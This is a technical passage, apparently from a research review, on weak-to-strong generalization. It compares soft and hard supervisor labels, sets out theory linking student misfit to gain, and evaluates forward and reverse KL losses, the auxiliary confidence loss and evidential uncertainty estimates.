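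This is good evidence that weak-to-strong supervision works outside OpenAI's models, at least on this kind of task. But the PGR values aren't directly comparable with the originals. Burns and colleagues calculated PGR from accuracy, while EleutherAI used the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones.

EleutherAI then tried to improve on ordinary training, mostly without success:

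- **Relabelling by the student:** They used the trained student to label its own training data again and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this gave no consistent gain.
- **Different losses:** A loss that also rewards the student's confidence in its own answers beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 and 0.079 in two one-sided tests). Two other losses were not convincingly better either.
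- **Simple classifiers on the student's activations:** They used these to make predictions directly, to remove the 10% of weak labels that looked most suspicious, or to replace the weak labels altogether. All of these did poorly compared with ordinary training, apart from occasional wins on single datasets.

Chance alone would produce at least 16 wins out of 21 about 1.3% of the time. That figure counts only wins, while the tests EleutherAI used also take the size of each difference into account. The confidence loss must therefore have done worse by relatively large margins on the other five datasets. A developer who switched to it would probably gain a little on most tasks and might lose more on a few.

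EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge about these tasks. The failure of several alternatives only weakly supports this, and EleutherAI warns that its negative results may not extend to larger models. The replication provides little evidence on whether soft labels work better than hard ones, because the standard setup used soft labels from the supervisor and none of the alternatives tested hard labels.

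### Comparisons with a weak supervisor

The clearest test of label form with weak supervisors is an ablation by Cui and colleagues, in which they removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. Five models of about one billion parameters supervised Llama-2-7B on slot filling, which means extracting details such as a time or a place from a spoken command. The supervisors wrote out their answers as text, and the researchers trained the student on these in three ways:

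| Label for each token | Score (F1) | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: the supervisor's token counts as certain | 0.656 | −0.145 |
| Partly soft: the supervisor's token with its probability | 0.704 | 0.453 |
| Completed: the same, with the remaining probability spread over other tokens | 0.721 | 0.668 |

Averaged over three training runs per label type, the student did slightly worse than its supervisors with hard labels and recovered two-thirds of the gap with completed labels. PGR varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.20, 0.31 and 0.17, but the difference between hard and completed labels is still more than five times its standard error. The difference between partly soft and completed labels is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

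The weak and strong models split words into tokens differently, so their token probabilities don't correspond directly. Cui and colleagues multiplied the supervisor's token probabilities to get a probability for each word, then used the student's own confidence to split that into probabilities for the student's tokens. For example, a word with a probability of 0.6 might become two tokens with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.75, which multiply to 0.6. They used the student's output distribution to share the remaining probability among other tokens. The completed labels are therefore not the supervisor's full soft labels, because they contain its confidence in its answer but not its ranking of the alternatives.

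The ablation combined five supervisors through a special loss, so it doesn't show that hard labels from one supervisor would fail with ordinary cross-entropy. The supervisors scored between 0.65 and 0.68 and the ceiling was 0.748, so small changes in score produced large changes in PGR. Still, the result supports the idea that a strong student benefits from knowing which of its supervisor's answers are doubtful.

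Experiments on images provide more indirect evidence. In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained larger image classifiers on the outputs of smaller ones, using photographs in 100 classes. In one experiment the students saw only the weak teacher's soft labels, and there was no run with its hard labels for comparison. A teacher with 72.4% accuracy produced a student with 77.9%, compared with 79.9% for the same student trained on true labels. Across five pairs of models, the accuracies imply PGRs between 0.48 and 0.84. These figures would be too favorable if the teachers had trained on the same photographs as the students, as is common in distillation, because their labels would then have been more accurate than their test scores suggest.

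Guo and colleagues ran a related comparison between true labels alone and true labels combined with the weak teacher's soft labels. Adding the soft labels improved the student's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points in 9 of 11 teacher-student pairs, and reduced it by 0.6 and 1.8 points in the other two. Every teacher was less accurate than its student would have been on its own, so greater teacher accuracy can't explain the gains. They more likely come from information in the teacher's probabilities, such as which classes resemble each other. This suggests that a weak teacher's soft labels can contain useful information that correct hard labels lack, but the effect is small and unreliable.

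Liu and Alahi also used both hard and soft labels from weak image classifiers, but their main result is how much their method of combining several supervisors improves on using one, which doesn't compare the two kinds of label. Other recent studies also vary something other than label type. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), in which a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters supervises one with 14 billion, mainly tests when the student should use the weak labels at all.

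### Preference labels

Preference learning would be a natural place to test soft labels, because a reward model already produces them. It gives the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. A difference of 0.2 gives 0.55 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95, but both become "A is better" when converted to hard labels.

Researchers often convert soft labels into hard ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) labels the reply that the weak reward model scores higher as "chosen" and the other as "rejected", regardless of the difference in scores. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) also trains strong reward models on a weak model's preferences, but it studies the effect of test data from a different source.

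*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues for keeping the probabilities because they reflect finer differences between replies than binary labels do. These probabilities can come from a vote among several people or from an AI model's scores. The argument is plausible, but Burns and colleagues used soft labels for reward modelling and still got poor results, which shows that keeping the probabilities is not enough to make weak supervision work. Hard labels might have done better or worse on the same data.

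### Evidence from stronger teachers and from people

Most direct comparisons of soft and hard labels come from ordinary distillation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks Are More Productive Teachers Than Human Raters*, trained students on the outputs of image classifiers and found soft labels slightly better than hard ones. *Pool-Select-Refine for Allocation-Aware Generative Dataset Distillation* (2026) trains classifiers on small sets of synthetic images, and soft labels did as well as hard ones or better at every set size. Both studies aim to preserve what a good model or a full dataset would teach, so the developer wants the student to follow its labels closely. With a weak supervisor, a student that does this also copies the supervisor's mistakes.

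The same caveat applies to labels from people. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) compares training on the full spread of several people's answers with training on a single hard label. On a set of difficult photographs, accuracy was practically the same, at 78.1% with soft labels and 78.5% with hard ones. The soft-label model's probabilities were much closer to the spread of human answers, and it could train for longer before overfitting. The human spread is worth learning in itself because it records real disagreement, but a weak supervisor's spread partly reflects its own uncertainty, and reproducing that is useful only if it helps the student find the right answer.

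Hard labels can distort probabilities even when the supervisor is very good. *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* (2024) studies a supervisor that sees information the student lacks. Suppose a group of cases look identical to the student, but the supervisor can see that the true probability of "yes" is 0.6 for half of them and 0.2 for the rest. The student should answer 0.4. Labels sampled from the supervisor's probabilities are "yes" 40% of the time, which teaches the student the right value, but labels that name the most probable class are "yes" 50% of the time, which teaches it 0.5. The problem disappears only if the rounding errors cancel out. This applies to any supervisor whose confidence varies for reasons the student can't see, although a weak supervisor's probabilities may be wrong to begin with.

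Some evidence favours hard labels. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) covers methods that use a model's predictions on unlabelled images as training labels, and it finds that hard labels are the dominant choice. One reason is that they push the boundary between classes further away from the examples. Some of the studies it covers got better results with soft labels, and it mentions sampled labels as an alternative. Pseudo-labelling often involves models of similar strength, so it is closer to weak-to-strong supervision than distillation from a large teacher is. But hard labels may be popular partly because they are convenient, and their popularity is weak evidence of how large their advantage is, if they have one.

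| Source | Supervisor and student | Task | Labels compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | **Weak to strong:** five models of about 1 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B | Slot filling | Hard, partly soft, completed | PGR −0.145, 0.453, 0.668 |
| Guo and colleagues | **Weak to strong:** smaller and larger image classifiers | Photographs, 100 classes | True labels with and without the teacher's soft labels | Soft labels helped in 9 of 11 pairs |
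| Wang and colleagues | **Ordinary distillation:** image classifiers | Image recognition | Hard, soft | Soft slightly better |
| *Pool-Select-Refine for Allocation-Aware Generative Dataset Distillation* | **Dataset distillation:** image classifiers | Synthetic images | Hard, soft | Soft equal or better |
| *Distributions In, Distributions Out* | **People to model:** several annotators, image classifier | Difficult photographs | Hard, soft | Equal accuracy, soft closer to human answers |
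| *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* | **Better-informed supervisor:** a predictor with extra information | Two-class prediction | Most probable class, sampled | Sampled gives more accurate probabilities |

*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) provides a design for a better experiment. It compares soft labels with sampled labels, which are redrawn before each pass through the data so that only sampling noise can make the students differ. A control run shuffles the probabilities among the examples to test whether a label's uncertainty must match its example or whether any softening would work. Its labels come from human annotators, but the method needs only a probability for each class. Researchers could therefore run it on a weak supervisor's labels and add a run with most-probable-class labels, using the same questions and the same student throughout. With models as small as EleutherAI's,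 this would take fairly little compute.

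## Why can the student surpass its supervisor, and how does the training loss matter?

A student surpasses its supervisor when it learns the supervisor's correct judgements without learning all its errors. Theorists have found several ways this can happen, mostly in simplified models where the student trains only a last layer on fixed features. One group of results links the student's improvement to its misfit, the error that remains after it fits the supervisor's labels as well as it can.

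### Misfit and gain

Suppose two items look identical to the student, so it has to give both the same value. The true value is 0.6 for each, but the supervisor labels them 0.9 and 0.5. A student trained with squared loss settles on the average, 0.7. The mean squared errors are:

- Supervisor's error: (0.3² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.05
- Misfit: (0.2² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.04
- Student's error: 0.1² = 0.01

The student's error equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The supervisor's labels are 0.1 too high on average, and the student learns this bias. It cannot reproduce the difference between the two labels, so that part of the error disappears.

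Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version of this for squared loss. Let g be the true function, w the supervisor's and s the student's, and let E denote the average over inputs. Then:

E(s − g)² ≤ E(w − g)² − E(s − w)²

The last term is the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The theorem makes no assumptions about the supervisor, but it makes three about the student:

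- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set.
- The set contains the true function.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's labels over the whole distribution of inputs.

A student that trains only a linear last layer satisfies the first assumption.

If the student's function s moves a small fraction t of the way towards the truth g, the new function is still in the set by convexity, so it cannot be closer to the supervisor's labels w than s is. Expanding the squared distances shows that t²E(g − s)² + 2tE[(g − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0. Dividing by t and letting t go to zero gives E[(g − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0. The supervisor's error is E(g − s)² + E(s − w)² + 2E[(g − s)(s − w)], so it is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

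A large misfit is evidence of improvement only if the student can represent the truth. If the true values in the example were 0.9 and 0.5, the supervisor would be perfect. The student would still answer 0.7, with the same misfit of 0.04, but its error would rise from zero to 0.04.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee for a student that sees n labels and can only get within a squared distance ε of the truth. This version adds an error term that grows with √ε and sampling terms that shrink in proportion to 1/n^(1/4). If ε is 0.01, then √ε is 0.1, which is twice the guaranteed gain in the example with 0.20 and 0.05, ignoring constants. Halving the sampling terms takes 16 times as many labels. The guarantee is therefore weak under realistic conditions, although the gain matched the misfit almost exactly in their experiments on synthetic and real data.

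If the student can reproduce the supervisor perfectly, the misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain. This fits the linear experiment by Burns and colleagues, in which students that could compute everything their supervisors could were barely more accurate than those supervisors. In this theory, a strong student has features that make the truth easy to express and the supervisor's errors hard to express. Charikar and colleagues found that when data are scarce, a less expressive model can learn better features and should then count as the stronger one.

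Large language models seem to have this property to some degree. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, even though the larger ones had more capacity to copy them. But with ordinary training, students of every size still copied some errors, as in the linear experiment.

### From squared loss to classification

Language models usually train with cross-entropy instead of squared loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove a similar inequality for it. Write KL(a‖b) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ a(k) log[a(k)/b(k)], and CE(a, b) for the cross-entropy −Σ a(k) log b(k). Averaged over inputs:

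CE(truth, student) ≤ CE(truth, supervisor) − KL(student‖supervisor)

This guarantee requires training to minimise the misfit term, KL(student‖supervisor). Ordinary training minimises KL(supervisor‖student), so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The convexity assumption is also a problem because it now applies to the probabilities the student can produce, and averaging the outputs of two logistic classifiers doesn't usually give another logistic classifier. For example, if one classifier switches from "no" to "yes" at 0 and the other at 10, their average has a plateau at one half between those points, and no single logistic curve has such a plateau. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore have the student average the outputs of k classifiers on the same features. This adds an error that shrinks to zero as k grows, and in their experiments the gain followed the misfit closely with k around 100.

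Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop the assumptions that the student's functions form a convex set and include the truth. They average over repetitions of the whole procedure with different training data. Many supervisors could have led to the same student, so they compare the student with the average of those supervisors. Their inequality has an extra error term that grows with the student's distance from this average. When the student matches the average, the term is zero and the expected gain equals the expected misfit.

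This suggests that students benefit from having several supervisors, because the supervisors' average is less affected by chance features of any one training set. In the paper's experiments, students of an ensemble had lower test loss than students of a single supervisor. However, a developer normally cannot compute the average that the theorem uses, and so cannot use the theorem to predict whether a particular student will improve.

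Xu and colleagues completely solve the case where the supervisor is linear and the student has a very large number of random features. The extra term vanishes, and the misfit approaches B(1 − n/d) for n < d, where B is the variance of the supervisor's predictions, n is the number of labels and d is the number of input dimensions. With half as many labels as dimensions, the misfit is half the variance. As n approaches d, the misfit goes to zero because the student has enough labels to reproduce the supervisor. The supervisor is easy to improve on here because its weights are almost entirely noise around a small average.

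### Learning from almost random labels

A student with the capacity to reproduce its supervisor may still surpass it if it has too few labels to learn to reproduce it. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove this in a theoretical setting where the supervisor is barely better than a coin flip. In benign overfitting, a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still does well on new examples.

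In their model, the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and the true label depends on the sign of one hidden direction. Supervisor and student are both linear classifiers on fixed features. The supervisor's features are a subset of the student's, so the student can represent everything the supervisor can. The student's advantage is that the hidden direction stands out more in its features. Training has three steps:

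1. The supervisor learns from n true labels. Its accuracy approaches 50% as n grows, because the number of features grows even faster.
2. It gives hard labels to m = n^u new examples, where u is greater than 1.
3. The student fits all m labels exactly, using the smallest weights that do so.

The student's accuracy also approaches 50% if u is below a threshold that depends on the features, but approaches 100% if u is above it. If the threshold is 1.1, for example, a supervisor trained on 10,000 true labels has to provide more than about 25,000 weak labels for u to exceed it.

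The student's accuracy is 1/2 + arctan(λ)/π, where λ is the ratio of true signal to noise in its predictions. Ratios of 0.1, 1 and 10 give accuracies of 53%, 75% and 97%. The supervisor's labels contain a weak signal of the true direction. This direction stands out in the student's features, so the signal adds up over many labels, while the supervisor's errors spread over a huge number of other features and have little effect on the student's predictions.

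The student needs many weak labels, but far fewer than it has features. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the supervisor once labels greatly outnumber features. The sharp change in accuracy from 50% to 100% holds only in the limit, and accuracy rose gradually in simulations with n = 50. Real tasks are also unlikely to have a true direction that aligns so closely with the student's features.

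Wu and Sahai remark that, with two classes, training on the supervisor's real-valued scores instead of its hard labels would change only constant factors in this model. Soft labels would not move the threshold, but a constant factor can still matter to a developer with limited examples.

The case for logits is stronger when there are many classes. With 1,000 equally common classes and 10,000 examples, ordinary hard labels mark each class as correct only about 10 times. Wu and Sahai also analyse multilabel supervision, in which the supervisor gives a separate yes or no for every class. If each class gets a "yes" on half the examples, the student gets about 5,000 positive examples of each class.

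The student succeeds with weak multilabels under the same conditions as in the two-class case. Wu and Sahai argue that, under some conditions, a student trained on weak multilabels would also choose the single right class, while a student trained on the same number of true one-class labels would fail. Like multilabels, logits provide information about every class on every example. The analysis used hard multilabels, so it supports logits only by analogy.

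### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher

The two-item example also shows that a more accurate supervisor does not always produce a more accurate student. The true value was 0.6 for both items, and labels of 0.9 and 0.5 gave the supervisor an error of 0.05 and the student an error of 0.01. A second supervisor that labels both items 0.75 has an error of only 0.0225, but the student can reproduce these labels exactly, so its error is also 0.0225, higher than the 0.01 it had with the first supervisor.

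Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, develop this into a theory for squared loss and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. In the simplest case, the student's error is the error it would have after training on true labels, plus whatever part of the supervisor's error it can represent. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisor's average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen, for example, if the student's error after training on true labels were 2 and the supervisor had errors of 1 and 4 in two separate directions. The student's error would then be 2 + 1 = 3 if it could represent only the smaller error, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it could represent only the larger.

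Developers who combine several supervisors face the same problem, because the weights that make the combined labels most accurate can be very bad for the student. These weights may nearly exclude a supervisor whose large errors the student would have filtered out anyway.

Unlabelled data may not be enough to find the right supervisor. In another example by Li and Cai, each input has three independent features, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1, and the student can use only u and z. One supervisor predicts 2u + z + v and the other −2u + z − v. The truth is either u/2 + v or its negative. The first supervisor's student learns 2u + z, with these results:

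| Truth | First supervisor's error | Its student's error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 1 worse |
| −(u/2 + v) | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 better |

For the second supervisor, the rows are reversed. The inputs, labels and trained students are the same whichever truth holds, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which supervisor to prefer. Choosing between them requires true labels, and the number needed depends mainly on how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved. With five supervisors, there are at most four such differences, however many features the student has.

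Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the supervisor for which the supervisor's error minus the student's misfit is smallest. This difference is their upper bound on the student's error, and computing it also requires some true labels to estimate the supervisor's error. Both methods come from analyses that don't cover full fine-tuning of a language model, where changing the labels also changes the features. Still, they are consistent with the finding by Burns and colleagues that label sets of equal accuracy produced very different students.

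Regularisation, which keeps a model's weights small so that it fits less noise, also affects which errors the student filters out. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights. A supervisor trained with too small a penalty fits noise in its own training labels, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove some of that noise. If the supervisor's penalty was optimal or too large, a student of the same kind can never beat it.

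A student with fewer features than labels can always improve on an under-regularised supervisor by using a small enough penalty. If it has more features than labels, the penalty has to fall within a certain range, and sometimes no value works.

Moniri and Hassani describe two other ways a student can beat even a well-tuned supervisor. The student's regularisation may suit the task better, for example by penalising irrelevant features more than relevant ones. Or the student may learn an easy, task-specific part of the answer from the supervisor while keeping a harder part it learned in pretraining. This second way is closest to the usual explanation for language models.

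### Forward and reverse losses

The training loss can also affect how much of the supervisor's error the student learns. With p for the supervisor's probabilities and q for the student's, as before, the main alternatives are:

- Forward KL: Σ p(k) log[p(k)/q(k)]
- Reverse KL: Σ q(k) log[q(k)/p(k)]
- Reverse cross-entropy: −Σ q(k) log p(k)

Forward KL is the usual loss for soft labels. Reverse cross-entropy equals reverse KL plus the entropy of the student's predictions, which measures how spread out they are. Minimising reverse cross-entropy therefore also favours confident predictions.

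Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when q equals p, so a student that can assign any probability to each item will match the supervisor under either loss if it trains until the loss stops falling. Its PGR is then 0. Any difference between the results of the two losses must therefore come from limits on the student's capacity or training.

Reverse cross-entropy has a different minimum. With two classes, where p and q are the probabilities of the same class, it becomes:

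loss = −log(1 − p) − q log[p/(1 − p)]

Reverse cross-entropy is linear in the student's probability q, so it is lowest at q = 1 when the supervisor's probability p is above 0.5, and at q = 0 when p is below 0.5. At p = 0.5, the loss is the same for every q, so the label has no effect. With forward or reverse KL, that label would train the student towards 0.5. With more than two classes, reverse cross-entropy similarly trains the student towards certainty in the supervisor's top class.

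The gradients show how strongly each label pulls. Let z be the student's logit and v = log[p/(1 − p)] the supervisor's. The gradient with respect to z is q − p for forward KL, q(1 − q)(z − v) for reverse KL, and −q(1 − q)v for reverse cross-entropy. For a student currently at q = 0.6, this gives the following values, where a negative gradient raises the student's probability:

| Supervisor's probability | Most-probable-class label | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy |
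|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Tie | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 0.55 | −0.40 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.70 | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.20 |
| 0.95 | −0.40 | −0.35 | −0.61 | −0.71 |

Reverse cross-entropy works like a hard label that counts for more when the supervisor is confident.

The student's limited capacity matters in the earlier example, where it must give ten similar items the same probability. Forward KL averages the supervisor's probabilities, while reverse KL averages its logits. In Case A, where the supervisor's confident labels are right, the true class gets a probability of 0.65 under forward KL and 0.74 under reverse KL, and reverse cross-entropy pushes it towards 1. In Case B, where the confident labels are wrong, the true class gets 0.35 under forward KL and 0.26 under reverse KL, and reverse cross-entropy pushes it towards 0. The reverse losses therefore make the student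 rely more on the supervisor's confident labels than forward KL does.

Limited training matters because the reverse gradients contain the factor q(1 − q), which is small when the student is already confident. Suppose the student gives a class probability 0.99 and the supervisor gives it 0.05. The gradient is 0.94 with forward KL, about 0.07 with reverse KL and 0.03 with reverse cross-entropy. In a short training run, a student with a reverse loss would mostly keep its confident predictions. This is useful if pretraining made those predictions accurate, but it also makes the student slow to correct its confident mistakes.

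Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, justify reverse KL differently. Forward KL heavily penalises the student for giving a low probability to any class that has substantial probability under the supervisor, so a student with limited capacity spreads its probability widely. Reverse KL penalises the student for giving probability to classes that the supervisor rates as unlikely, so the student concentrates on the supervisor's main answer. Yao and colleagues argue that this is better with a weak supervisor, whose smaller probabilities may be mostly noise. But their experiments have only two classes, so there are no minor classes to ignore. Any benefit there more likely comes from the extra weight on confident labels and the slower correction of confident students.

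Both reverse losses require the supervisor's probabilities. A hard label gives the other classes a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A developer could replace the zeros with a small positive number, but every label would then have the same confidence, so the loss could no longer weight examples by confidence.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues used a more direct way to let the student disagree with its supervisor, which was to include the student's own predictions in its training target. For a two-class task, each training step works as follows:

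1. The student computes its probability q for every example in the batch.
2. The method sets a threshold so that exactly half of these probabilities lie above it. With unbalanced classes, the fraction should match the class proportions estimated from the weak labels.
3. Each prediction becomes a hard label h, which is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.
4. The new target is (1 − α)p + αh, where p is the supervisor's soft label.
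5. The student trains on this target with ordinary cross-entropy.

The weight α rises steadily from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training, so the student first learns the task from the supervisor. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the supervisor gives a class a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold. At the start of training, the target is 0.3, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and lowers the student's probability. When α reaches 0.5, the target is 0.65 and the gradient is 0.15. At α = 0.75, the target is 0.825 and the gradient is −0.025, which makes the student slightly more confident in its disagreement.

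On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The student also overfitted less to the weak labels. When the gap between student and supervisor was wide, using true labels to choose when to stop training added about 15 percentage points to PGR with the ordinary loss, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss is therefore more practical when true labels are missing.

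The gain from the confidence loss depended on the gap between the supervisor and the student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The narrower gap in EleutherAI's replication may partly explain why it found no statistically significant average gain. The confidence loss also helped little, or did harm, on datasets where larger models do worse even with true labels. It makes a student more confident in its existing predictions, so it can't be expected to help when those are wrong.

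Choosing the threshold requires an estimate of the class proportions, which is practical only when there are few classes. This balancing made little difference on most datasets but helped significantly on a few. Burns and colleagues also tried simpler losses that just push the student's probability away from 0.5. These generally did worse, and failed when the classes were very unbalanced.

Another variant set the target by multiplying the supervisor's probabilities by the student's and rescaling the result. It beat ordinary training on two tasks but did much worse than the main method. It doesn't need a threshold, so Burns and colleagues suggest it could be adapted to text generation.

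### Tests of the reverse losses

Yao and colleagues compared the losses on preference data, where the model predicts which of two replies is more harmless or more helpful. They used 4,000 examples with true labels to train the supervisors, 4,000 with weak labels to train the students, and 4,000 for testing. Six pairs of GPT-2 models and two datasets gave 12 settings. Reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. Because the settings share models and data, these results are somewhat weaker evidence than 12 independent comparisons would be.

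They also tested larger models from the Qwen2.5 family on the harmlessness data. The average accuracies over three runs were:

| Supervisor and student | Cross-entropy | Forward KL | Reverse cross-entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion to 7 billion parameters | 95.00% | 95.07% | 95.36% | 95.28% |
| 3 billion to 14 billion | 95.90% | 95.70% | 96.10% | 95.80% |
| 7 billion to 14 billion | 96.12% | 96.44% | 96.82% | 96.51% |

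Cross-entropy and forward KL, shown in the first two columns, have the same gradient, so any difference between them should come from training randomness or implementation details. They differ by up to 0.32 percentage points. Reverse KL beats forward KL by at most 0.22 points, which is too little to count as an improvement. Reverse cross-entropy beats ordinary cross-entropy by 0.20 to 0.70 points, which is more promising but still small.

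The differences were larger when Yao and colleagues swapped the two probabilities in a random share of the weak labels. With 30% swapped, the student supervised by the smallest GPT-2 model reached 81.6% with cross-entropy, 89.5% with reverse cross-entropy and 90.0% with reverse KL. The advantage was smaller for larger students, and with 10% swapped the reverse losses sometimes did slightly worse. Each result comes from a single run. Random swaps are also easier for a student to overcome than a weak supervisor's consistent mistakes, so this test may overstate the benefit.

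Xu and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, got less consistent results. They compared reverse cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy and the auxiliary confidence loss on harmlessness and helpfulness data. They also tested two combinations. Confidence-adaptive cross-entropy uses reverse cross-entropy for the supervisor's least confident labels and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. Symmetric cross-entropy is a weighted sum of both losses on every example. The results for models from the original Qwen family were:

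| Task | Supervisor and student | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Auxiliary confidence | Confidence-adaptive | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 1.8 billion to 7 billion parameters | 96.45% | 95.93% | 96.40% | 96.75% | 96.50% |
| Harmlessness | 1.8 billion to 14 billion | 96.03% | 94.93% | 95.65% | 96.08% | 95.70% |
| Harmlessness | 7 billion to 14 billion | 96.48% | 95.75% | 96.13% | 96.58% | 96.13% |
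| Helpfulness | 1.8 billion to 7 billion | 68.45% | 69.08% | 68.80% | 69.20% | 69.25% |
| Helpfulness | 1.8 billion to 14 billion | 66.03% | 67.45% | 67.73% | 69.20% | 68.65% |
| Helpfulness | 7 billion to 14 billion | 67.90% | 69.13% | 69.20% | 69.78% | 70.85% |

In six comparisons on each task, three of them with GPT-2 pairs, reverse cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy every time on helpfulness but only once on harmlessness. The auxiliary confidence loss had the same record. Both losses push the student towards confident answers, which seems to have improved results on helpfulness, where accuracy was low, and slightly worsened them on harmlessness, where it was already high. With only two tasks, though, the difference could have another cause. The harmlessness results for reverse cross-entropy also conflict with those of Yao and colleagues with Qwen2.5.

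Xu and colleagues also shrank the supervisor's soft labels towards 0.5 while leaving the preferred class unchanged. Accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy fell rapidly, but with reverse cross-entropy it stayed high even when a label of 1 became 0.5005. This shows that reverse cross-entropy still works when the supervisor's confidence is too low on every example. It doesn't show that using reverse cross-entropy on uncertain labels is better than using hard labels, because the shrinking would not have changed hard labels.

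Confidence-adaptive cross-entropy gave the most consistent improvement. It beat ordinary cross-entropy in all 12 comparisons, with a median gain of about 0.2 percentage points and a maximum of 3.2. The developer must choose what share of the labels to treat as low-confidence, and the method relies on the supervisor's confidence to identify them.

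## How can the supervisor's uncertainty be estimated and used?

A supervisor's probability can reflect uncertainty in the outcome itself (aleatoric uncertainty) or the supervisor's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Suppose it predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and gives reply A a probability of 0.75. If three in four people do prefer A, a better supervisor could not improve on this prediction. But if the supervisor was trained on very few replies of this kind, more data or a better model would reduce its uncertainty. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen et al., 2024) notes that epistemic uncertainty is often high for inputs unlike the training data.

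A soft label of 0.75 can mean that preferences are split or that the supervisor lacks the knowledge to judge. The student should learn 0.75 in the first case and rely on its own knowledge, where it has any, in the second. The label can't distinguish the two cases because its two probabilities sum to 1, which leaves only one free number, the 0.75 itself.

Training several copies of the supervisor on different data separates the two kinds of uncertainty, but it multiplies the compute required. Sampling a single supervisor repeatedly on the same question doesn't separate them, because the samples only estimate the probabilities it already assigns to each answer.

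### Counting evidence

Evidential deep learning gets both numbers from one run of one model. Instead of a probability, the model gives each class k an amount of evidence e(k), which can be any number from zero up. With K classes, the formulas are:

- α(k) = e(k) + 1
- S = the sum of α(k) over all classes
- probability of class k = α(k)/S
- uncertainty = K/S

The values α(k) define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. Its mean is the ordinary soft label, and it becomes narrower as S grows. For a yes/no question, some examples are:

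| Evidence for yes and no | Probability of yes | Uncertainty K/S | Standard deviation of that probability | Probability after one more observed "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| (2, 0) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| (26, 8) | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| (17, 17) | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

Evidence of (2, 0) and (26, 8) gives the same soft label, but one contrary observation would change the first probability by 15 points and the second by only two. The first row has no evidence for either label, while the last has strong evidence that both are about equally likely.

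### Whether training finds the right amount of evidence

A network has to learn these amounts from labels alone, and the usual losses train it poorly for this. One common loss for a label y is log S − log α(y), which is ordinary cross-entropy on the mean probability. Evidence of (2, 0) and evidence of (26, 8) therefore give the same loss on every label.

A second term, the regulariser, has to determine the amount of evidence. It penalises evidence for any class other than the label. Suppose a model gives the same evidence for every item in a group, and three-quarters of the items are labelled "yes". With a very small regulariser, the loss is lowest at the least evidence that gives a probability of 0.75, which is 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no". This holds whether the group has four items or 4,000, because the average loss depends only on the proportions of the labels. If the regulariser has a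 weight of 1, the best evidence for "yes" falls to about 0.78, with a probability of 0.64 and an uncertainty of 0.72. The uncertainty therefore depends on the developer's choice of weight and hardly at all on the amount of training data.

Another common loss, the cross-entropy averaged over the whole Dirichlet distribution, has the opposite problem. Without a regulariser, training pushes the uncertainty towards zero however few labels there are. For the same group of items, the loss falls from 0.708 with evidence (2, 0) to 0.577 with evidence (26, 8), and it approaches 0.562 as the evidence grows without limit.

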